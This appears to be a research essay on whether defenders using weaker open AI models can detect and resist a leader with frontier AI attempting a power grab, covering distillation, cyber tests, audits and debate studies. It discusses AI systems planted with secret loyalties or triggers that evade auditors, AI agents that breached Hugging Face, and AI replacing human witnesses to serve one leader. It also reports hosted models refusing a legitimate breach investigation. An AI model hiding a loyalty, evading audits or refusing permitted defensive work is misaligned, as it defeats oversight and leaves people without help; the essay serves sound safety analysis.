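The developers of open models are already short of computing power. Ho reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, so something must be compensating for much of the shortage.

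Distillation is the most important candidate. Ho notes that developers can distil DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, with about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words). MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's outputs. One nearly as large as R1 scored 94% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with R1's 97%, and 73% on a harder one, compared with R1's 80%. The smallest, with about a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters, scored 84% on the first benchmark but only 29% on the second. Distillation can therefore pass on much of a model's ability, but far less of its harder skills when the model being trained is very small.

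Ho guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times smaller but doesn't remove it. Distillation also helps trailing developers less when a model has to learn by trial and error, as it does to carry out long tasks.

Followers can also copy methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Once one company has shown that a method works, others can put all their effort into it without worrying that it may lead nowhere. But Ho doubts that copying makes up for much of the shortage, because the frontier companies can copy as well. Even a follower that learned a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

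People who expect open models to stay close behind give further reasons. The main training methods are well known, and job advertisements reveal what companies are working on. Chinese developers have made real improvements of their own. Without a large training run, trailing developers can also get more out of a finished model by retraining it for a particular job, giving it more time to reason, or improving the software that lets it use tools. Companies had tried to stop distillation by hiding their models' reasoning, and Anthropic had cut off customers in China, but until the summer of 2026 these measures had not noticeably widened the gap.

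The attempts have since become more serious. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires foreign data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips to Chinese companies. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One source said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

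The Korean broadcaster SBS, in *"우리는 끝났다"* ("We are finished"), relays a report that someone at DeepSeek estimated that a complete block on distillation would increase the lag behind the best American models from between three and six months to nine months. The estimate comes from a single unnamed source, and Chinese companies have a reason to make the restrictions look harmful. If it is right, and capability doubles every four months, the capability gap would grow from a factor of 2 at a four-month lag to 4.8 at nine months, even if AI did not speed up AI research.

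Distillation will be hard to block completely. After Anthropic and OpenAI acted against it, Chinese developers turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into industry (The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

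Most of these ways of catching up depend on the leader releasing something. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot use, and they don't know that a result is possible until the company announces it or an employee talks. The lag has stayed short for commercial models, but it might grow for a model that a plotter keeps secret. Defenders could still benefit from published research, from employees who changed jobs and from developers who made the same discovery independently. Secrecy would also cost the plotter income, as Christiano argued in his reply to Kokotajlo.

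### Signs that progress is compounding

The public evidence so far does not show that feedback has sped up frontier progress. In the scores Epoch published in May 2026, the frontier rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. That is about 13 points a year, close to the average rate since September 2024.

Open models still fell further behind during that time. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, one of the strongest open models of July 2025, scored 145.8, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 the following April. The gap to the closed leader grew from about 4 points to about 8. Since the frontier had not sped up, the open models must have slowed down, which does not fit the feedback argument. The slowdown is uncertain, though, because Epoch's margins of error for single models are about as large as the change. On Mozilla's curves, open models appear to be improving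 faster than closed ones.

Raschka's figures for lag at launch show no clear increase. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days in November. Lags also vary a lot from year to year. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. A rise of two or three months could easily be part of this variation.

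The gap may have grown at the end of 2026. In September, the best closed model led Kimi K3 by 53 points to 44 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65 to 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of the increase may come from a change in the index's method between the two dates. A week later, Raschka put the same open model only 93 days behind. The larger score gap and the short lag can both be true if the best closed models have just made a large jump, because a lag counted in months takes time to reflect one. A single jump would not show that the gap is compounding, since models improve in steps.

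The AI companies know more about their own research, but their self-reports can mislead even when accurate. Suppose a company announces that its AI does a quarter of its research work. If the AI did that quarter instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33 times as fast, and a doubling time of four months would fall to three. If the lag stayed at four months, the gap would grow from a factor of 2 to about 2.5. The real gain would be smaller if the AI made mistakes that people had to fix, or if researchers were already waiting for chips. It could be larger if the AI also made the remaining work quicker.

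Four observations would be better evidence that progress was compounding:

- The frontier's doubling time shortens over several releases in a row, on a test that stays the same.
- The gap widens while the lag in months stays the same, and keeps widening after the next open models come out.
- Companies get more improvement than before from the same amount of computing power. Spending more on chips would also raise capability faster, but the leader would then have bought his lead.
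- The leading company pulls away from American rivals with similar computing power. Chip controls hold back Chinese developers, so a gap that opened only between the two countries could have a simpler explanation.

These signs would appear first in a company's unreleased models. If capability doubled every month and the company waited three months to release each model, its best model would be eight times as capable as the one the public was testing. To get an earlier warning, defenders would need independent testers inside the leading companies who could run the same tests on unreleased models and publish the results without company approval.

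## Whether weaker AI can detect a stronger actor's preparations

Defenders who have no testers inside the leading company can still look for signs of the plot. A plotter gives orders, buys equipment, dismisses officials and uses computing power, and other people can see much of this. He may also break into computer systems, or plant a secret loyalty in an AI system that others rely on. Weaker AI is far more useful for detecting some of these actions than others.

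### Orders, purchases and dismissals

For visible acts, the available records often limit detection more than the strength of the defenders' AI does. Suppose an agency has 40 inspectors and normally loses about four a year. If 12 leave in one year, a spreadsheet is enough to show that this would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. A patient leader could spread the eight extra departures over four years. Six inspectors would then leave each year, and chance produces a year at least that bad about one time in five. Defenders who add up all four years would find 24 departures instead of the usual 16, which would happen by chance less than one time in twenty. A stronger model could do no better with these counts, because they contain no more information.

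A better model helps only if it uses other records. It might read the inspectors' case files and notice that most of those who left had been auditing the same defence contractor. Open models can already read case files, so an oversight office with the files and an open model is better placed than a newspaper with a frontier model and only a press release. Detection becomes adversarial when the leader writes the records. He can label a month's work on 10,000 chips as routine testing, and an outsider with only the log can't tell that it was something else. Forethought recommends that developers share how they use their computing power, but this information is much more useful if somebody other than the leader collects it.

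Some acts are hard to hide from the people involved. An order has to reach whoever will carry it out, and a dismissed inspector knows he was dismissed. AI weakens this protection when it replaces those people. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a government AI project gradually replaces its human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Each replacement looks like ordinary automation, and after the last one, no human is left to witness his orders. Defenders would have to raise the alarm before then.

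Defenders might also see all the preparations for a power grab and still fail to stop it. In another scenario, a president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put his directives first, with only minimal checks that they obey the law. People can notice this without AI, but the courts let him continue even though the press protests and officials resign.

### Finding software flaws before an attacker does

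To hack an army's AI adviser or a ministry's network, a plotter usually needs a flaw in the software. Defenders can find and repair the flaw first. The code does not change in response to their search, so good enough AI could do this job, provided it can find the flaws that stronger AI finds.

The security firm AISLE tested this after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE gains if customers believe this, because its product uses AI to find and repair flaws.

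AISLE gave eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, the function that contained each flaw, so the models did not have to find the relevant code. They also got some explanation of what the function did and, for OpenBSD, a hint about the kind of arithmetic to consider. Each model answered in a single reply, without tools.

All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, a common type of mistake in which the program copies data from the network into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits. The smallest of the eight uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw is subtler, because finding it requires recognising that two numbers can be so far apart that the program compares them wrongly. Only one model worked out the whole flaw.

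After Fort published these results, a reader gave the smallest model the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE then tried six models on the repaired code, three times each, and they raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs. The table shows the results for five open-weight models.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the repaired code as safe | Worked out the OpenBSD flaw |
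|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs | Yes |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | No |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Partly |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No |

Three of these models classified the FreeBSD code as vulnerable whether or not it was, so their yes-or-no verdicts were uninformative. Fort accepts that the test gives an upper limit on what the models would find unaided, because they were shown the right code. He replies that a well-designed scanner also narrows the search before a model looks closely.

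Semgrep, which also sells tools for finding flaws, tried the harder version of the task. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it reports giving five models the whole file containing each flaw and asking them to find a vulnerability, eight times per model. Three were leading closed models, though not Mythos, and two were models Semgrep counts as open-source. None reliably found either flaw. On the OpenBSD file, Claude Opus 4.6 missed the flaw every time. Qwen 3.6-plus, one of the two open-source models, mentioned the right function every time but listed it first only once. The models did better when Semgrep gave them the function alone.

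This undermines AISLE's claim that cheap models could do what Mythos did, but it doesn't show that open models were worse than publicly available closed models, because those failed too. Semgrep also noticed that Opus and Qwen tended to succeed in different places, so a defender might gain more by using both than by running the better one twice.

AISLE also built a simple scanner that feeds a model every file in a program, to test whether cheap models could find flaws without anyone pointing them to the right code. Fort's *System Over Model* explains that one request summarises the file, a second looks for flaws, and several more rounds check each finding. Given the whole FreeBSD file and no pointer to the function, GPT-OSS-120b found the flaw in three runs out of three, GPT-OSS-20b in two and Qwen3 32B in one. The scanner also enabled GPT-OSS-20b to recognise the repaired code in every run,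 after it had failed every time in the first test.

AISLE then used GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model, to scan the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, in ten hours. The scan produced hundreds of findings. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising and reported several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old. Three open-weight models later found that error too when AISLE gave them the file. But Fort had tuned the scanner to find memory errors, the same type as the FreeBSD flaw. He doesn't report finding the subtle OpenBSD flaw this way, and the scanner reliably found only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier discovered in another program, OpenSSL.

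A security researcher who sells courses on such methods repeated the work with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files. According to clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, both models seemed to miss the flaw at first. When he reran Gemma on the relevant file, it found the flaw 17 times out of 17. With GPT-OSS-20b, the flaw survived the review stage in 11 of 14 attempts.

Repetition can therefore make up for some weakness. If a model finds a flaw with probability p each time, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is

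1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that finds a flaw in one out of three runs has an 87% chance of finding it within five runs. A model that finds it 2% of the time needs about 100 runs to do as well, and one that can't find it at all won't be helped by more runs. A fixed level of capability is therefore enough to catch flaws that the defenders' model sometimes finds, as long as they can run it enough times. This method gives defenders with weaker AI no protection against flaws that only the leader's model can find.

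More runs also produce more false alarms. Gemma's first scan reported 30 flaws. When clearbluejar checked them by hand, only one was real, and it wasn't the flaw he was looking for. He then had the model check whether an attacker could reach each reported flaw, which cut the list to five. The same check kept the original FreeBSD flaw every time he fed it in. A legislature's two security specialists could work through five reports, but not hundreds.

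Open models do even better on some types of flaw. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, an open-weight model beat Mythos at finding flaws that let a website user open someone else's records by changing an identifier. It found more of the known flaws with fewer false alarms, and each run cost $4.29. However, Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method and had set it to look for many types of flaw at once. The security firm SRLabs reported that a small open model on a laptop flagged about as many flaws in two apps as leading models did, though fewer of its findings may have been real.

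Frontier models have a much clearer advantage in turning a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview did this 181 times with flaws in Firefox, while Opus 4.6 had managed it twice in several hundred attempts. Fort points out that defenders seldom need to build attacks, because they can repair a flaw without exploiting it. However, a working attack is the surest proof that a flaw is real, so users of a model that can't build one have more reports to check.

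### The lag in cyber skills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared open and closed models more systematically, although its tests mostly measure an attacker's skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

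On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, so defenders with the same budget could run GLM-5.2 more than twice as often.

AISI tested only cyber skills, so it warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. The simulated networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are weak evidence of how well either model would catch an intruder. A model could be four months behind at hacking and much further behind at noticing a forged order or examining another AI for a secret loyalty.

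AISI also says its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart supports this caution. The Decoder reports that the open model Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks.

### Catching an intruder

Catching an intruder is more of a contest than repairing flaws is, because an intruder inside a network can change his behaviour to avoid notice. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a rare case in which the intruder had some of the strongest AI available. Fortune (2026) reports that the OpenAI models behind it included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

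Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company discovered the intrusion from several security alerts taken together. Its monitoring system uses a language model to pick out the important alerts, but Hugging Face does not name the model. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered the company's main systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July, after about two and a half days. The response was quick enough to limit the damage to Hugging Face, but it would have been too slow against plotters who needed only one false message from an army's AI adviser. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

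OpenAI had the stronger AI but took longer to understand what had happened. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July for help cancelling stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that its own agents had caused the breach.

Fortune reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the commercial models that refused to analyse the record of the attack. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Their AI agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model on their own servers also kept the stolen credentials off another company's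 servers.

The refusals show how much access matters. The closed models may well have been more capable than GLM-5.2, but their users could not get them to do the job. Hugging Face advises other organisations to prepare for an emergency by choosing and vetting a model they can run themselves, though it says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. These refusals came from rules meant to stop hackers, but a leader who controlled the supplier could also order it to turn investigators away.

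The incident is weaker evidence about capability, because GLM-5.2 had a complete record to work from and the agents had left thousands of traces in a few days. A human plotter who could wait a year might leave a few dozen, spread among millions of ordinary events. The staff did have to separate decoys from real trails, which makes the case a little more impressive, but nobody has shown how good the decoys were.

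Hugging Face also did not find out who was responsible. It said in its 16 July disclosure that it did not know which model had powered the agents, and the answer came from OpenAI. In a power grab, who was responsible could be the most important thing to find out. In Forethought's scenario, a head of state attacks his own country's infrastructure and blames a foreign power. Investigators could reconstruct every step of the attack and still not know whether to believe him. He would also have reason to plant evidence against the foreign power, and better AI could help him make it more convincing.

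### Finding a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is the hardest preparation to detect, because auditors may not see the AI system misbehave until the power grab. In its April 2025 report, Forethought thought that planting one unnoticed in a prominent system would be very difficult. Researchers had built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them. But training AI to deceive its users took a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice, and the deception was crude and easy to discover.

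Forethought expects both obstacles to weaken as AI takes over the research from employees and becomes able to hide a loyalty in subtler ways. It acknowledges that detection methods will improve too, and that hiding a loyalty may be no easier than finding one. Even then, it thinks auditors could fail because their AI may be weaker than the leading company's, or because they may not have enough access to the model's internal workings and training data.

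Auditors with too little access to a system can miss a hidden loyalty, however good their own AI is. Suppose a system acts on a secret loyalty only after it receives a particular sequence of five words, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 10,000. Auditors who could only send the system messages and read its replies would need more than 3,000 years to try all 10²⁰ possible sequences, even at a billion a second. A better model would not help them guess a random sequence. They would have to look for other evidence, such as the training examples that taught the system to respond to those words, the code that inserted the examples, or signs in the system's internal workings.

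Once auditors have all of this, the capability of their AI matters again. Searching training data for planted examples is like searching procurement records for a disguised purchase. A modest model would notice a crude attempt, but a leader with better AI could spread the planted material over thousands of innocent-looking examples. Forethought warns that secretly loyal systems already working inside the company could also put great effort into making their successors pass the tests.

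Forethought is most concerned about cases where one project has so large a lead that nobody else has the expertise to vet its systems. In its scenario of a government project, security testers examine the systems rigorously, but no outside organisation can find the systems' hidden loyalties because the project's AI is more advanced than anyone else's.

Auditors could ask to use the leader's own AI, but if that AI is also secretly loyal, it might help hide what they are looking for. They would have to choose between a weak tool they trust and a strong one that might be working against them. This is the clearest case for the relative-advantage view among detection tasks, because even unlimited access would not make up for a tool too weak to understand what it was examining.

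More auditors would help only if their methods differed. Forethought recommends testing by several independent groups. If five groups each independently had a 30% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, at least one would succeed 83% of the time. If they all relied on the same open model and the same published methods, the figure could be close to 30%, because they would probably all miss the same things.

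Auditors could avoid the search by training a new model from data and code they had inspected. But this would cost about as much as the original training run, so few organisations outside the leading companies could afford it. Auditors would also have to be sure the data and code contained nothing harmful, which is part of the problem they were trying to avoid.

Weaker AI would probably be more useful for monitoring how a company makes its models. Forethought notes that the crucial time to prevent a secret loyalty may be long before an army buys anything. While people still do some of the research, creating a loyalty requires someone to order a training job, change the data or override a colleague's objection. A modest model can check each day whether two authorised people approved every change and whether the computing power used matches the declared work. This would be close to a threshold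 task if executives could not tamper with the records, and Forethought recommends security that is robust against senior executives. If a loyalty still went undetected, an army that bought from several suppliers would at least not have given one person control of all its systems.

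## Whether weaker AI can give sound advice against a stronger adversary

Defenders who notice a power grab have to decide how to respond. The governor whose police the president wants to take over would ask her AI adviser whether his order is lawful and how to respond to him. The first question is fixed, but the second is about a president who can adapt his plans to hers.

Exams can test advice on fixed questions, but the closest evidence about advice against an opponent who adapts comes from experiments in which AI systems persuade people, bargain with one another or argue before a judge. The stakes in all these experiments were far lower than in a power grab.

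### Questions of law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions, without letting them search the internet. There were 305 multiple-choice questions with four options and 737 questions that required a written answer. Two AI models graded the written answers from 0 to 1 against an expert's answer. One of the graders, GLM 5.2, was also among the 15 models tested. The table shows five of the models.

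| Model | Weights | Multiple-choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 90.5% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 86.9% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 85.9% | 0.45 |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 85.6% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 66.2% | 0.35 |

GLM 5.2 scored within the margin of error of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 on the multiple-choice questions, and only Gemini was reliably better. A good open model therefore does nearly as well as closed models on this kind of question, though the test did not include the newest closed models.

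The written answers are more worrying, for strong and weak models alike. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong provision or did not exist. The models whose answers sounded most to the point also tended to be less accurate, so a governor without a lawyer could easily trust the wrong model. On the multiple-choice questions, the models did worst in administrative and procedural law, averaging 71%, and a dispute over who commands her police would probably depend on those subjects.

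Several of the hardest questions were about a document the models had not seen or a judgment issued after their training. The governor's staff would probably gain more by giving GLM 5.2 the statutes and recent judgments than by switching to Gemini. This would not remove every error. In an older American study cited by Manrique and colleagues, commercial legal tools that look up sources still answered 17 to 33% of questions wrongly.

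### Persuasion and the human ceiling

The president will also campaign for his order, and the governor has to answer him. In 2024, better models seemed likely to add little to such a campaign. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and tested them on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their small advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic, where extra capability stops helping once a model is good enough.

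Those were single messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured AI in conversation, where each tenfold increase in a model's scale was associated with a further 1.59 percentage point shift in opinion. If the trend held that far, and effective compute counted as scale, the 243-fold lead of Fogelson and colleagues' frontier developer would add about 3.8 points. How a developer fine-tunes a model can matter more than its size, so defenders could close some of this gap by tuning an open model for persuasion, although the leader could tune his model too.

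Neither study compared AI with expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did, in four experiments with 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

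The human persuaders had an incentive to try hard, since the best in each expert group won up to £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved | Extra shift achieved by AI |
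|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

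AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. The number of claims predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

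These results undermine any general claim that AI cannot out-persuade trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was narrower. It concerned persuading people to act against their own interest, which a few pence for charity hardly tests. They also had in mind people with simple tools, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting. There may still be a limit to how convincing an argument of a given length can be, but if so, AI gets past it by making more arguments, and the president's office can do that too.

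The governor's case calls for an experiment in which a stronger and a weaker AI argue with the same person, but each conversation had only one persuader. Every AI persuader was also a leading closed model. If persuasion comes mostly from the volume of text, an open model that writes just as fast should have much of the same effect.

Her adviser could also help listeners check claims instead of arguing with them. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader made false claims. The share of claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims with software that extracted each one and searched the web for evidence. A citizen's own AI could do the same during a conversation. This is close to a threshold task as long as the leader does not control the sources the AI searches.

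The effects also fade. Five to ten months later, AI's shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This helps defenders if the president spends years wearing down the courts, because he has to keep persuading people, but not during a three-day coup. Another limit may help the governor more, because her officers already know her. The persuaders in the study were strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust.

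### Bargaining through agents

If the governor refuses the order, she and the president may negotiate, and both may let AI agents handle part of the negotiation. Anthropic's Project Deal tried a harmless version of this with 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. An AI interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent with a $100 budget then bargained for them in an office marketplace. The agents could not consult the employees they represented.

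Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four parallel versions of a market in which AI agents traded on behalf of employees. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did, each about a fifth of the $12 median price. The same lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $35 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

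The people with the weaker agent mostly did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If each had chosen by tossing a coin, 17 or more would have picked Opus about one time in six. This evidence is limited because Anthropic sells the better model, and so gains if people worry about this, and because the participants were its own employees, haggling with friendly colleagues over small sums. But a governor might also not discover that her agent had bargained badly, since she could not see what a better one would have got.

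In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property between older models. They compared sales in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides with sales in which a weaker model played the buyer or the seller. Weaker sellers received 9.5% less on average, and 14% less in the worst case. Weaker buyers paid up to 2% more.

Some of the weak agents' losses had little to do with the opponent's skill. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exceeded its owner's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers told the seller their budget when asked, despite instructions warning against it, and then paid more than the list price. A competent model avoids such mistakes against any opponent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply contracts, found two separate effects: more capable models captured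 more of the gains from a deal, and they were better at avoiding contracts that left their own side worse off.

Suppose the president offers the governor immunity from prosecution if she hands over control of the police. Her AI adviser's most important job is to recognise whether the offer is worse than no deal, and it only needs to be good enough to do that. Getting the best possible terms depends on how her AI compares with his. Recognising a bad offer may also depend on that if his AI can hide the catch in the wording.

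A leader with police powers would also know more about a defender than the defender knows about him. Current agents seem poor at exploiting such knowledge. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this accurately and early, but did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the final terms. This weakens the relative-advantage view for now, but better models may be able to use such knowledge when they bargain.

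### A weak judge and strong debaters

Defenders might try to get sound advice from powerful AIs by having two equally capable systems defend opposite answers while a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Researchers proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

In early studies of models that are now old, whether debate helped weaker judges depended on whether the debaters had information the judges lacked. A 2024 study by Khan and colleagues found that debate made weaker judges more accurate when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that, without such hidden information, judges who heard a debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question on their own.

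In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges answered before and after reading the debate. In another version, the judge questioned a single advocate arguing for one answer, which was false in half of the sessions.

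| Judge | What the judge heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One advocate | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B (small, open) | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes were statistically significant for GPT-5.2, for Gemma, for Sonnet with one advocate, and for people judging a debate. Gemma started with the right answer nearly three times in four, but did no better than a coin toss after a debate between stronger models. Carro and colleagues point out that the gap between debater and judge was small for the proprietary models, so we may learn little from their mixed results about much weaker judges.

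If the governor's adviser reads only the president's case, her position is closest to Sonnet's sessions with a single advocate. Those sessions suggest that she should have both sides argued and make the decision herself. But the same model argued both sides in the experiment, so she would need an advocate about as good as the president's to reproduce it, which supports the relative-advantage view. Carro and colleagues did not test what happens when one debater is weaker.

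How the judge uses what it hears also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems whose answers a program could verify. Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking its word for them. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, so long exchanges of rebuttals may be unnecessary. For the governor's adviser, checking claims means looking up each provision that the president's lawyers cite instead of deciding whose argument reads better.

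Another method has the stronger systems work through their disagreement together. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judges but did slightly worse for stronger ones. It could help a court with access to two strong models from independent suppliers, but it would not help against the president, whose AI has no reason to cooperate.

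### Three advisers instead of one

If a single weak adviser is unreliable, the governor could ask several and follow the majority. Suppose each is right with probability p about whether an order is lawful, and their errors are independent. Three advisers give the right majority answer if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The sum is

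3p² − 2p³.

If three advisers are each independently right 75% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. But if the president's AI writes a misleading legal argument that cuts each adviser's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time, and the governor would do better to ask one adviser. With more advisers, the majority would be right even less often.

| Each adviser is right | Three advisers | Five advisers | Fifteen advisers |
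|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 84% | 90% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 32% | 21% |

Majority voting therefore turns a moderate advantage for the defenders into a large one, but it does the same for an opponent who can push the advisers' accuracy below one half.

Real models do not make independent errors, because they learn from much of the same text. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that as the number of advisers grows, the variance of the share who are right approaches p(1 − p)ρ instead of zero, where p is each adviser's chance of being right and ρ is the average correlation between their answers' correctness. Adding more advisers therefore does not guarantee a more reliable majority.

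Suppose legal advisers were as similar as the forecasting models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, so that they all gave the same answer 77% of the time and otherwise answered independently. If each adviser were right 75% of the time, a majority vote of three would be right 77% of the time, compared with 84% if they always answered independently. A majority vote of fifteen would be right 80% of the time, compared with 98%.

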